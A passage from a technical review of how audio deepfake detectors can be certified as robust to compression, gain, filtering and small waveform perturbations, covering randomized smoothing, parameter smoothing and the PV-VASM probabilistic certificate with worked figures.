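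Abdullah and colleagues attribute this fragility to training on resynthesized speech. The explanation is plausible, since the two detectors with the highest EERs after compression had that training. But three of the four other detectors were already poor on uncompressed speech, so their EERs had less room to rise. The fourth, XLS-R-SLS, was usefully accurate before compression and had no such training, yet its EER rose to 23.4%, almost as high as that of W2V2-AASIST. Conventional codecs also degraded detection. On Fake-or-Real, XLS-R-2B had an EER of 1.06% after conventional compression at 96 kbps and 35.67% at 12 kbps. Everyone agrees that such compression preserves the label, but a certificate for "compression" is not very informative unless it specifies a range of bitrates.

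One remedy for errors on neurally compressed audio is consistency training, in which a detector based on XLS-R receives each recording together with a neurally compressed copy. The loss adds the usual penalty for misclassifying either version to 0.7 times the distance between the detector's internal features for the two versions. The second term trains the detector to ignore whatever the codec changed. The detector's average equal error rate (EER) after neural compression was 12.77%, compared with 28.67% for seven existing detectors.

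That comparison makes the remedy look more general than it is. Their own detector without consistency training averaged 24.1%, and nearly all of the improvement in that average came from Fake-or-Real, where the EER fell from 41.93% to 9.82%. The EER barely changed on In-the-Wild, from 23.53% to 23.44%, and it rose from 8.28% to 18.04% on uncompressed In-the-Wild recordings. The detector also became worse at catching the generated fakes in *CodecFake+*, where its EER rose from 21.81% to 31.28%, although it improved on those collected by Xiao and colleagues. XLS-R-2B, which had performed very poorly on compressed speech, had an EER of only 3.67% on the *CodecFake+* fakes. The spoof label may therefore work well for Chen and colleagues' purpose. A detector can become more stable under a codec but worse at detecting generators that use codecs, and a stability certificate would not show that loss.

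### Which class suffers

A codec can make real speech look fake or fakes look real, and an EER on compressed speech does not distinguish between these effects. To separate them, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested compressed real speech against untouched fakes, and then untouched real speech against compressed fakes.

At low bitrates, DAC and EnCodec mainly caused the detector, AASIST, to misclassify real speech as fake, while it still detected compressed fakes easily. This fits the finding in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) that detectors associate diffuse codec noise with synthesis. X-Codec, which puts more weight on the content of speech, had the opposite effect. It left real speech fairly recognizable as real but hid signs of synthesis in fakes.

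With DAC, a bank would reject genuine customers. With X-Codec, an attacker could make a fake harder to detect by running it through the codec. The label is not in dispute in this second case, because a compressed fake is still a fake under all of the definitions.

Kim and colleagues also changed the codec instead of the detector. They added small trainable modules to DAC and trained them with AASIST as a guide, so that the decoded audio kept the evidence that AASIST uses. At 0.5 kbps, AASIST's EER fell from 63.47% to 13.66%, and two detectors not used in the training also improved. But 0.5 kbps is an extremely low bitrate; ASVspoof 5 used EnCodec at 1.5 kbps or higher. The method also works only if the codec's operator adopts it, and an attacker would have no reason to do so.

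### What a certificate has to state

The failure rate for random transformations, as defined earlier, compares the new decision with the old one. Where the label may change, it should compare the new decision with the correct new label. Let y be the true label of a recording and r(y, φ) the label that the chosen rule assigns after the transformation φ. The failure rate is then:

q(x) = P[h(φ(x, θ)) ≠ r(y, φ)].

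For gain or MP3, r(y, φ) is y, so the failure rate is the same as before if the detector classified the original correctly. For EnCodec, the failure rate depends on the labeling rule. Suppose a detector classifies a real recording as spoof at 97% of the bitrates in some range. Its failure rate is 0.97 under the ASVspoof 5 rule but 0.03 under the *CodecFake+* rule, so with enough draws it could receive a certificate with a tolerance of 0.05 under the *CodecFake+* rule.

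A certificate therefore has to name each change, its range and its label rule. A bank that wants to catch impersonation without rejecting customers on compressed lines might choose the following, with ranges borrowed from Li and colleagues for noise and pitch and from ASVspoof 5 for the two codecs:

| Change | Range | Real speech becomes | Fake speech becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | SNR of 5 to 40 dB | Bona fide | Spoof |
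| MP3 | 45 to 256 kbps | Bona fide | Spoof |
| Pitch shift | Up to 2 semitones | Bona fide | Spoof |
| EnCodec applied to a finished recording | 1.5 to 24 kbps | Bona fide | Spoof |
| Conversion to another person's voice | Named systems and target voices | Spoof | Spoof |

The rule for EnCodec depends on how the tester used the codec, whatever the codec was designed for. The tester knows whether the tokens came from a real recording, so they can always apply the rule in a test. A company that screens uploads for any synthetic processing could reasonably label real speech passed through EnCodec differently, but its certificate would then not be comparable with the bank's.

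Real and fake speech also need separate figures. With low-rate DAC, a detector could keep nearly all its decisions on fakes but lose most of those on real speech. The combined figure would still look good on a test set like ASVspoof 5's, where about 80% of the recordings are fakes.

Certifying a detector against each change separately does not certify it against their combination. A caller may speak in a noisy room over a line that uses a neural codec, and a detector that withstands the noise and the codec separately can still fail when both are present. The combination needs its own entry in the list, with the order of the changes and a range for each.

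## Can a guarantee cover every small change to the waveform?

An attacker can go beyond the changes on a tester's list, such as gain and MP3 compression, and alter each sample of a fake separately to find a faint disturbance that changes the detector's decision. The useful guarantee against this attack is a worst-case certificate that covers every waveform within a certain distance of the recording. Randomized smoothing can provide one for a detector of any size, but the distance it covers is very small for audio.

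Distance here is the norm of the disturbance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the samples. A certified radius R covers every disturbance with a norm below R, whether the attacker puts it all into one click or spreads it over the whole recording.

### A vote among noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from an ordinary classifier and turn it into a vote. Applied to a spoofing detector, the method adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every sample, runs the detector on the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. The smoothed detector gives the answer that wins most often:

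H(x) = the class c for which P[h(x + η) = c] is largest,

where h is the original detector's decision and η is the noise.

Suppose the detector labels a fraction p of all possible noisy copies of a recording x as "spoof", where p is more than half. If an attacker adds a disturbance δ to x, the noisy copies of the altered recording have the same distribution as before, shifted by δ. Because the two distributions overlap, the detector's outputs on the first limit its possible outputs on the second.

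That limit comes from the worst possible detector that labels a share 1 − p of the first cloud "bona fide". Those points could be anywhere, but they do the most harm where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the shifted density to the original depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. The worst detector therefore labels points "spoof" up to a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and "bona fide" beyond it.

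Only one dimension now matters. Along the direction of δ, the noise follows an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For a share p of the copies to fall on the "spoof" side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. The attacker's shift uses up ‖δ‖ of that distance, so the share of "spoof" answers falls to no less than

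Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half, and the vote keeps its winner, as long as

‖δ‖ < R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For example, if 97.7% of the copies are labeled "spoof", the boundary is 2σ away. A disturbance of norm σ leaves at least 84% of the copies labeled "spoof", and one of norm 2σ could reduce that share to 50%.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that this formula gives the largest R that can be guaranteed without knowing more about the detector. For any disturbance longer than R, some detector with the same share of votes would change its smoothed decision. The theorem assumes nothing about the network's architecture, so, unlike deterministic verification, it applies to XLS-R as easily as to a small model.

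### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the tester draws N noisy copies and calculates a lower confidence bound on p. When all N copies agree, the bound is α^(1/N), where α is the error level. This is the same calculation as the earlier one with 688 filter settings.

Park and colleagues used 10,000 votes and α = 0.001 in their tests on spoken keywords. A unanimous vote then gives p ≥ 0.001^(1/10,000) = 0.99931, and Φ⁻¹(0.99931) = 3.20. With their weakest noise, σ = 0.0025, the radius is R = 0.0025 × 3.20 = 0.0080.

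To see what this means in decibels, compare R with the norm of the recording. The keyword clips last one second, which is 16,000 samples, and have a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 1, so their norm is √16,000 = 126.5. The largest disturbance that the certificate covers has an SNR of

20 log₁₀(126.5 / 0.0080) = 84 dB.

The largest disturbance the guarantee covers is nearly 16,000 times weaker in amplitude than the speech. Even rounding to 16 bits can exceed that limit. For speech at an RMS level of a tenth of full scale, rounding adds a disturbance about 81 dB below the speech, or roughly 11,000 times weaker.

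More votes help, but slowly. The table assumes unanimous votes, an error level of 0.001 and the same one-second clips with σ = 0.0025.

| Votes | Lower bound on p | Radius as a multiple of σ | Weakest SNR covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50 | 90.6 dB |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46 | 86.3 dB |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20 | 84.0 dB |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81 | 82.5 dB |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35 | 81.3 dB |

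If even a few copies get the other answer, the radius shrinks by more than extra votes can restore. When 100 of 10,000 copies do so, it drops from 3.20σ to about 2.21σ. If the share stays at 1%, no number of votes can raise the radius above 2.33σ.

Park and colleagues report a median radius equal to the unanimous maximum, so at least half of the votes must have been unanimous. That was still true with noise eight times as strong (σ = 0.02), which brought the certificate to 66 dB. With the stronger noise, the share of keywords correctly classified and certified with some positive radius fell only from 92.25% to 92.10%, while the share for environmental sounds fell from 68.70% to 65.53%. The keyword classifier could therefore probably have tolerated louder noise and a larger radius. Whether smoothing is useful depends on how much louder the noise can get.

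### Working backwards from 30 dB

Suppose a bank wants a certificate for every disturbance at an SNR of 30 dB or weaker. For a one-second recording at RMS level 1, the radius must be 126.5 / 31.6 = 4.0. With 10,000 unanimous votes, σ must be 4.0 / 3.20 = 1.25. The smoothing noise would be about 2 dB louder than the speech, and the detector would have to give the same answer on all 10,000 noisy copies. With a million votes, σ could fall to 0.92, but the noise would still be nearly as loud as the speech.

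The reason is that random noise spreads over all 16,000 dimensions of the waveform, and only a tiny part of it points along any one disturbance. The whole noise has a norm of about σ√n for n samples, but the certificate covers only about 3.2σ. In decibels:

SNR covered = SNR of the smoothing noise + 10 log₁₀ n − 20 log₁₀ Φ⁻¹(p).

For one second of audio and 10,000 unanimous votes, the last two terms come to about 32 dB, so the largest certified disturbance is about 32 dB weaker than the added noise, whatever noise level the tester chooses. The XLS-R and AASIST detector described earlier takes 64,600 samples, about four seconds, which widens the gap to 38 dB. Certifying that detector against disturbances 30 dB weaker than the speech would require noise 8 dB louder than the speech.

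This seems to conflict with Korzh and colleagues' finding that certificates for speaker recognition improved as recordings got longer, until the benefit levelled off. But they compared recordings at a fixed radius, which is a smaller fraction of a longer recording's norm. That makes the radius easier to certify, but it covers only disturbances that are fainter relative to the recording.

A longer recording could help by giving a detector more evidence. Cohen and colleagues note a similar effect in images, which tolerate stronger noise at high resolution before their content becomes unrecognizable. If the tolerable σ grew with the square root of the recording's length, the disadvantage of length would cancel out. Experiments would have to show whether it does for spoofing detectors, and the levelling off in speaker recognition is not encouraging.

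Attackers often limit the change to each sample instead of the norm of the whole change. With the limit of 0.002 per sample that Kamel and colleagues suggested, a disturbance of 64,600 samples can have a norm of 0.51, so the noise level σ must be about 0.16. For speech at an RMS level of 0.1, that noise is 4 dB louder than the voice, so a certificate against even this faint attack would need a detector that can find traces of synthesis under it.

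Results on images give some idea of how accuracy falls as the radius grows. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at 3.0. The smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy also fell, from 67% to 44%. If pixel values have an RMS of about half of full brightness, these radii correspond to roughly 52 and 36 dB. Image certificates have therefore come closer to 30 dB than the published audio certificates, but with a large loss of accuracy.

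### Certificates for transcripts and speakers

Noisy copies of a sentence rarely produce the same transcript, so Olivier and Raj instead check whether each transcript is close enough to a reference sentence s. A transcript passes if its word error rate, which is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the length of s, is below a limit k. Because there are only two possible results, the theorem applies directly. If a share p of the noisy transcripts passes, more than half will still pass after any disturbance with a norm below σΦ⁻¹(p).

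This guarantee still allows errors that can change a sentence's meaning. With k = 0.25, up to four words in a 20-word sentence may be wrong, including a "not". In addition, the reference is the system's own output, which may differ from what the speaker said.

Olivier and Raj computed no certificates, because tens of thousands of runs per sentence took too long on their single graphics card. They did measure how the noise that smoothing adds affects recognition. The word error rate of DeepSpeech2, a recurrent speech recognizer, rose from 9.7% on clean speech to 27% with σ = 0.01 and 63% with σ = 0.02. Training for one more pass on noisy speech and voting word by word over 16 transcripts together lowered those rates to 9% and 12%. Spoofing detectors would probably need noise in their training too, since voting doesn't help if the base model fails on noisy copies.

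Korzh and colleagues did compute certificates, for speaker identification. Their systems turn a recording into an embedding, a list of 192 or 512 numbers scaled to norm 1, and choose the enrolled speaker whose average embedding, or centroid, is nearest. Instead of counting votes, they average the embeddings of the noisy copies. If e is this average and c₁ and c₂ are the two nearest centroids, they calculate

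u = 1/2 + e·(c₁ − c₂) / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖).

This number lies between 0 and 1 and is above 1/2 when c₁ is the nearer centroid. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(u), which is the usual formula with u in place of the share of votes.

Averaging limits the radius because u rarely comes close to 1. Even if the average embedding exactly matches the correct centroid and the runner-up centroid is perpendicular to it, u is only 0.854 and the radius is 1.05σ. A unanimous vote of 100,000 copies, the largest number used in the paper, would give 3.81σ at the same error level. This fits the paper's finding that ordinary smoothing over class probabilities gives larger radii when those probabilities are available, as they are for a spoofing detector.

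In their main experiments, Korzh and colleagues used three-second recordings, 1,118 enrolled speakers and σ = 0.01. The computation took about 30 seconds with the Pyannote model and 120 seconds with ECAPA-TDNN. Smoothing raised Pyannote's EER from 1.17% to 1.40% and ECAPA-TDNN's from 0.34% to 0.89%. When the researchers attacked Pyannote, it withstood much larger disturbances than the certificates covered, although they caution that stronger attacks might narrow the gap.

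The certification procedure calculates a separate confidence interval for the distance to each centroid, plus one for u, and each interval may fail with probability α = 0.001. The paper's formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.999¹¹¹⁹, or about 67%, that at least one of 1,119 intervals fails. The true figure is probably far lower because the intervals are conservative, but the formal guarantee at these settings is very weak. Setting α = 10⁻⁶ lowers the calculated probability to about 0.1%, and Korzh and colleagues found that α has little effect on their results. A detector with only two classes avoids the problem.

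They also note that each certificate applies to one recording and does not carry over to another sentence from the same speaker.

### Noise on the waveform or on the features

A radius is a distance in the space where the tester adds the noise. Many audio classifiers first convert the waveform to log-mel features, which are the logarithms of the energy in a set of frequency bands, calculated for each short frame of audio. If the tester adds the smoothing noise to these features, the theorem still holds, but the certificate covers small changes to the features instead of the waveform.

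A certificate for waveform changes and one for log-mel feature changes each cover recordings that the other does not. Reversing the sign of a waveform moves it by twice its own norm but leaves its log-mel features unchanged. Adding a very faint hiss to a silent pause hardly moves the waveform, but it can greatly change the log energy in a nearly empty frequency band.

On environmental sounds with σ = 0.02, Park and colleagues certified 68.42% of recordings with log-mel smoothing and 65.53% with waveform smoothing. These percentages describe different guarantees, so the higher one does not show that log-mel smoothing is more robust. The same problem would arise for a spoofing detector if a tester added noise to the output of XLS-R. The certificate alone would not limit how far an attacker could move those features by changing the waveform.

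Processing the waveform after adding noise can also lower the certified share. When Park and colleagues clipped the noisy waveform to the range from −1 to 1 before classifying it, the certified share of keywords fell from 92.25% to 80.05%. The certificate is still valid and covers the same set of waveforms, but it applies to the clipping step and the classifier together. That combination is the right system to certify if a real detector clips its input, and it would be wrong to quote the radius for the classifier alone.

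They also report that clipping made the total change to the waveform about 272 times as large as the added noise. Most of this change has little to do with smoothing and occurs because speech at an RMS level of 1 has peaks well above 1, which clipping cuts off. The change amounts to about 68% of the recording's norm. They give a larger factor, 351, for rescaling each noisy recording to its original peak. That is hard to reconcile with their formula, which should hardly change the waveform at this noise level, but it would fit scaling every peak to 1. The warning to report all processing steps is sound, but these factors do not measure what ordinary clipping or peak normalization would do.

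The report also has to include the recording's level. A radius of 0.01 on three seconds of speech corresponds to 87 dB if the speech has an RMS level of 1, and to 67 dB if the level is 0.1.

### Why ordinary edits fall outside

Turning up the volume by 10 dB multiplies every sample by 3.16. The change to the waveform then has a norm 2.16 times that of the original recording, which is an SNR of −6.7 dB. No realistic waveform certificate covers a change this large. The 84 dB certificate covers a volume change of about 0.0005 dB.

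Time shifts also fall outside the guarantee, even when they are much shorter than the half-cycle delay described earlier. At 16,000 samples per second, delaying a 200 Hz tone by one sample creates a disturbance only 22 dB below the tone, and higher tones change more. Filters, reverberation and codecs also change the waveform far more than these certificates allow. A waveform certificate is therefore almost useless for ordinary processing, even inaudible processing.

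### Smoothing over the setting

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) solves this problem for some changes to images by randomizing the setting of the change instead of the pixels. One example is contrast, which multiplies every pixel by the same factor, as gain does to every sample in audio.

Let G(x, u) be the recording x after a gain of u decibels. Two gains in a row simply add up:

G(G(x, a), b) = G(x, a + b).

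The smoothed detector now votes over copies with random gains, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 dB with a standard deviation of, say, 5 dB. If somebody has already changed the volume by *a* dB, the copies' gains are centred on *a* instead. The overlapping-clouds argument applies as before, but in one dimension from the start. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the radius is 5 × 3.20 = 16 dB, so the certificate covers every gain from −16 to +16 dB, or amplitudes from about one sixth to six times the original.

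Raising the volume by 16 dB moves the waveform by more than five times its own norm. The length of the recording no longer matters, because each copy involves only one random number.

The certificate covers only recordings that stay within range, because clipping is not equivalent to any single gain. If a phone raises the volume by 16 dB and cuts off the peaks, turning the volume down again does not restore them. Gain does not affect a detector that normalizes loudness first, so no vote is needed to prove that.

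### Which audio changes can use this

The method works directly if applying the change twice equals applying it once with another setting, and the rule for combining settings loses no information. Li, Rimanic and colleagues call such changes resolvable. In the simplest case, the settings add, as with gain.

A guarantee can cover some filters, such as Gaussian blur for images. The audio counterpart is a gentle low-pass filter with a variable strength s. Its attenuation in decibels is proportional to s at every frequency, so applying two filters in a row adds their strengths. The strength cannot be negative, and drawing s from an exponential distribution works better than drawing it from a bell curve.

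Suppose the filter strengths are drawn from an exponential distribution with mean m. If the recording has already passed through a filter of strength a, the total strengths of its copies follow exactly the same distribution as the strengths above a among copies of the original recording. A share e^(−a/m) of the original recording's copies have strengths above a. After 10,000 unanimous votes, at most 0.069% of the original recording's copies can give the wrong answer. Even if all of these lie above a, they remain a minority there as long as the share above a is more than 0.138%, which holds for a < 6.6m. If the average filter weakens 4 kHz by 1 dB, the certificate therefore covers filters of this shape that weaken 4 kHz by up to 6.6 dB.

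A sharp low-pass filter with a variable cut-off does not qualify, although it looks similar. After two such filters, only the lower cut-off matters. If somebody has already removed everything above 3 kHz, every random cut-off above 3 kHz produces the same recording. The detector could fail on that recording even if it had passed every vote on the original, because the chance of drawing a cut-off of exactly 3 kHz was zero.

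| Change | Effect of applying it twice | Smoothing over the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Decibels add | Works, apart from clipping |
| Filter of fixed shape and variable strength | Strengths add | Works |
| One fixed noise recording at variable amplitude | Amplitudes add | Works for that noise recording only |
| Time shift that wraps around at the ends | Shifts add | Works, but a tester can also try every shift |
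| Sharp low-pass filter with variable cut-off | The lower cut-off wins | Fails |
| Reverberation from different rooms | Usually matches no single room in the set | Fails in general |
| MP3 or neural codec | Each pass can lose more detail | Fails |
| Pitch shift or time stretch | Only roughly one larger change | Fails directly |

Whether a transformation is additive can depend on how it is implemented. Li, Rimanic and colleagues note that shifting an image is additive if mirrored pixels fill the gap, but not if black ones do. A time shift that fills the gap with silence is not additive either, because shifting back does not restore the speech that dropped off the end. However, the number of possible shifts is finite, so a tester can try them all. At 16,000 samples per second, shifts of up to a tenth of a second in either direction take 3,201 runs, fewer than a vote of 10,000. This gives a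 worst-case certificate for the original detector, without smoothing or an error level. Trying every setting also works for a codec with five bitrates, as long as the encoder always produces the same output from the same input.

One certificate can also cover several changes if they do not interfere with each other. Gain and a tone control that boosts or cuts treble meet this condition, so the tester can randomize them together. With standard deviations of 5 dB for the gain and 2 dB for the tone control, 10,000 unanimous votes certify changes of up to 16 dB in gain alone, 6.4 dB in tone control alone, or about 11 dB and 4.5 dB together.

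Pitch shifting resembles image rotation, which Li, Rimanic and colleagues treat as a harder case. Rotating an image by 15° twice differs slightly from rotating it by 30° once, because each rotation estimates pixel values between the existing ones. They therefore test many closely spaced angles with ordinary pixel noise. If every possible rotation lies within the certified radius of a tested one, the guarantee covers the whole range. They certified 30.4% of ImageNet images for all rotations up to 30° in either direction.

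The same approach would work for audio in principle, but the certified radii are too small to make it practical. Even with the 66 dB certificates, covering every change of playback speed that shifts the pitch of a one-second, 200 Hz tone by up to two semitones would require a grid of roughly 166,000 speeds, with neighbouring speeds only about 0.00014% apart. At 10,000 votes per speed, that is 1.7 billion runs. Speech contains higher frequencies and would need a finer grid. Codecs are harder still to cover, because rounding can make their output jump as a setting changes.

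### Running the smoothed detector

All certificates based on voting apply to the smoothed detector. *Position* (2025), a critical paper on certified robustness, describes how the method replaces the original model with a smoothed classifier, which then has the guarantee. A company that certifies the vote but runs the original detector once per call has no certificate for the decisions it makes.

Voting on every call multiplies the computation required. Park and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to identify the likely winner and 10,000 more to certify it. If one run of a detector takes 10 milliseconds, the certificate takes 101 seconds. Certifying the whole ASVspoof 5 test set this way would require about 6.9 billion runs.

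An operator who only needs a decision can use fewer votes, but the result may be unreliable near the edge of the certified set. The theorem guarantees only that the right answer keeps more than half of all possible votes. If its share is 50.1%, a sample of 100 votes will often give the wrong answer. Requiring a share of at least 60% leaves a margin but reduces the radius from 3.20σ to 2.95σ. A vote of 1,000 copies then goes wrong less than once in 100 million times, though each decision still takes 1,000 runs of a network with 300 million weights.

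Each kind of smoothing also covers only its own kind of change. A detector that votes over random gains, for example, has a guarantee for changes in gain but none for faint noise. For most changes, a bank that wants to keep its existing detector and run it once per call can realistically get only a probabilistic certificate based on sampling.

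## How can failure under random audio transformations be bounded?

PV-VASM provides this kind of certificate without changing the detector. It uses only the detector's scores on altered copies of a recording, so it also works for transformations where smoothing over a parameter fails, such as a sharp low-pass filter or room echo.

Most of the mathematics comes from *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021), which developed it for image classifiers. Kushnir and colleagues adapted it to spoofing detectors and changed several steps.

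### A weight for each score

For one recording that the detector classifies correctly, the tester draws a random setting θ, applies the transformation, and records Z, the probability that the detector assigns to the correct class. The detector misclassifies the transformed recording when Z is below 1/2, so the failure rate for this recording is q = P[Z < 1/2].

A tester who only counts failures treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 alike. PV-VASM uses the difference between them. It turns each score into a weight,

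w = e^(t(Z − 1/2)), where t is a negative number.

A copy with Z = 1/2 has a weight of 1. Every failure weighs more than that, and every success has a weight between 0 and 1. The average weight therefore cannot be smaller than the share of failures:

P[Z < 1/2] ≤ E[e^(t(Z − 1/2))].

This is the Chernoff inequality, which holds for every negative t, so the tester can look for the value that gives the lowest bound. Kushnir and colleagues search between −50 and −0.0001.

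| Score of the correct class | Weight at t = −10 | Weight at t = −50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0067 | 1.4·10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.8 | 0.050 | 3.1·10⁻⁷ |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.0067 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 148 |
| 0.0 | 148 | 7.2·10¹⁰ |

If every copy succeeds, the most extreme t gives the lowest average. Copies that all score 0.74 have an average weight of 6·10⁻⁶ at t = −50, so a recording can get a very low bound without the detector being especially confident. If some copies fail, their weights become very large at t = −50, and a value of t closer to zero gives a lower average.

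(For spoofs, Kushnir and colleagues keep recording the bona fide probability and reverse the sign of t, which comes to the same thing.)

### From the true average to a sample

Nobody can calculate the true average weight, μ, because that would take every possible setting. PV-VASM estimates it from k batches of n random settings each. It computes the mean weight in every batch, takes the largest of these means, and divides it by a number δ slightly below 1:

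A(x) = max(Y₁, …, Y_k) / δ.

Both steps raise the estimate. With δ = 0.9, the division adds 11%, so A(x) can fall below μ only if all k batch means are more than 10% below μ.

To limit the probability of that, let σ be the standard deviation of a single weight and c = σ/μ its coefficient of variation, which measures how much the weights vary relative to their average. The mean of a batch also has the average μ, but its variance is only σ²/n. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality states that a quantity with variance v falls at least λ below its average with a probability of at most v/(v + λ²). Here v = σ²/n and λ = (1 − δ)μ, which gives

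P[Y < δμ] ≤ (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + (1 − δ)²μ²) = 1 / (1 + n(1 − δ)²/c²).

The batches are independent, so the probability that all of them are too low is at most

p = (1 + n(1 − δ)²/c²)^(−k).

The tester must estimate c as well, and that estimate can also be too low. Kushnir and colleagues therefore split the error level α equally between the two risks. With α = 10⁻⁶, p must be below 5·10⁻⁷.

Suppose c = 1, δ = 0.9, n = 1,000 and k = 6. Then n(1 − δ)²/c² is 10, and p = 1/11⁶ = 5.6·10⁻⁷. This is just over the limit, so the recording gets no certificate, however low A(x) is. A seventh batch would reduce p to 5.1·10⁻⁸. With 20 batches, p is 1.5·10⁻²¹, far lower than necessary when c = 1, but the extra batches help when a recording's weights vary more. Six batches of 1,000 are enough only if c is below 0.99, while 20 batches allow values up to 3.06.

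### Estimating how much the weights vary

Kushnir and colleagues calculate the sample value ĉ from all m = n × k weights and then an upper limit c̃ for the true value, which they use in the formula for p. The limit comes from an approximation that the statistician A. T. McKay published in 1932. In the form given by Panichkitkosolkul (2009), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for a Coefficient of Variation of a Normal Distribution*, it is

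c̃ = ĉ / √((χ²/m − 1)ĉ² + χ²/(m − 1)),

where χ² is a low percentile of the chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For large samples χ²/m is close to 1, so c̃ is only a little above ĉ when ĉ is small.

The formula printed by Kushnir and colleagues omits the "− 1" in the first bracket, which can change whether a recording passes. With 20,000 draws and ĉ = 3, McKay's limit is about 4.2, while the printed formula gives 0.97. With 20 batches of 1,000, McKay's limit leads to p = 1.3·10⁻⁴, so the recording fails. The printed formula leads to a p of about 5·10⁻²², so the recording passes easily.

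The missing term is probably a misprint, because the paper's own results don't fit the printed formula. For background noise, the paper reports an average p of 0.18 with six batches of 1,000. With the printed formula, c̃ could hardly exceed 1 and p could never be more than about one in a million. Anyone who implements the method from the paper should restore the term.

McKay's approximation is intended for normally distributed data with a coefficient of variation below 1/3, as Forkman and Verrill (2008) note in *The Distribution of McKay's Approximation for the Coefficient of Variation*. PV-VASM's weights are often very skewed, and their coefficient of variation can be far higher, so the bound may not hold as stated. For large values of c, Kushnir and colleagues recommend a different estimate, such as one based on resampling the data.

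### What changed from CC-Cert

Pautov and colleagues' theorem assumes that c is about 1, and they did not estimate it. With their settings of 30 batches of 200 and δ = 0.9, p is then 3⁻³⁰, or about 5·10⁻¹⁵. If c were 5, p would be 10%. He and Chen (2026) make the same assumption in *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization*, where they certify image classifiers with ten batches of 100. This puts p at roughly 0.1%, but at c = 3 it would be 35%. Estimating c separately for each recording is the most important improvement in PV-VASM.

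CC-Cert also uses a different Z, the largest change in any class's probability, because an image classifier can have many classes. The decision cannot change if Z is less than half the gap between the probabilities of the top two classes. This test is too strict for a detector with two classes. If a recording scores 0.6 for the correct class, half the gap is 0.1, so a filtered copy that scores 0.75 counts as a possible failure even though the detector has become more certain of the right answer. Such false alarms can happen whenever the original score is below 0.75. PV-VASM avoids them by using the score itself.

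In a smaller change, PV-VASM uses a single t for all batches, whereas CC-Cert picks the best t for each batch and then takes the largest result. On the same draws, using a single t can only raise the bound, so PV-VASM's bound is slightly more conservative.

Using scores should give a tighter bound on the failure rate than counting failures does, and from fewer randomly transformed copies. Pautov and colleagues point out that counting needs at least 10,000 copies to establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, and they report certificates at 10⁻¹⁰ from 6,000 copies. They tested changes such as rotation, blur and brightness on two standard sets of small images. For rotations of up to 10° in either direction, they certified 71.0% of test images at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. The same classifier labeled 73.4% of images correctly at all 20 angles they tried.

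### The experiment on a spoofing detector

Kushnir and colleagues trained their wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST detector with two passes over a large mixture of public datasets, including ASVspoof 2019, ASVspoof 2021, ASVspoof 5, ADD 2022, ADD 2023 and Mozilla Common Voice. During training, they applied randomly chosen transformations to each recording in random order. These included every type they later certified the detector against, as well as codecs, cropping and reduced bit depth.

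The certificates are based on 300 recordings from the ASVspoof 5 test set, half real and half fake, all of which the detector classified correctly before they were altered. The transformations came from audiomentations and a related open-source library, with settings drawn uniformly from each range.

A recording counts towards probabilistically certified accuracy (PCA) only if it is classified correctly, A(x) is below ε, and p is below α/2. CC-Cert's version of PCA has no condition on p. The table gives PCA for batches of 1,000, with δ = 0.9, α = 10⁻⁶ and 20 batches per recording (six for background noise).

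| Change | Range in training | Range tested | PCA at ε = 10⁻⁵ | PCA at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter, cut-off | 3.4 to 7.5 kHz | 2.5 to 3 kHz | 97.7% | 99.0% |
| Gain, narrow range | −10 to +20 dB | −10 to +10 dB | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Gain, wide range | −10 to +20 dB | −10 to +20 dB | 88.0% | 89.3% |
| Band-pass filter, narrow range: centre; width ÷ centre | 200 to 4,000 Hz; 0.5 to 1.99 | 200 to 1,500 Hz; 1.2 to 1.5 | 94.3% | 95.3% |
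| Band-pass filter, wide range: centre; width ÷ centre | 200 to 4,000 Hz; 0.5 to 1.99 | 200 to 4,000 Hz; 0.5 to 1.99 | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Time stretch, speed | 0.8 to 1.25 | 0.75 to 1.35 | 81.0% | 89.0% |
| High-pass filter, cut-off | 100 to 400 Hz | 500 to 1,000 Hz | 84.3% | 87.7% |
| Pitch shift, semitones | −4 to +4 | −6 to +6 | 58.7% | 62.3% |
| Gain, low-pass filter and Gaussian noise together | Random combinations | −10 to +10 dB; 2.5 to 3 kHz; amplitude 0.01 to 0.03 | 57.3% | 68.0% |
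| Background noise, SNR | Not stated | 15 to 30 dB | 34.7% | 46.0% |
| Room reverberation | OpenSLR room recordings | OpenSLR room recordings | 8.0% | 11.0% |

For most transformations, PCA hardly depends on the tolerance ε. With the low-pass filter, 293 of the 300 recordings have a certificate at ε = 10⁻⁵, and only four more gain one at ε = 0.05. The detector's scores are probably close to 0 or 1 most of the time, so a recording tends to have either a very small bound or a large one.

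### Tested ranges and training ranges

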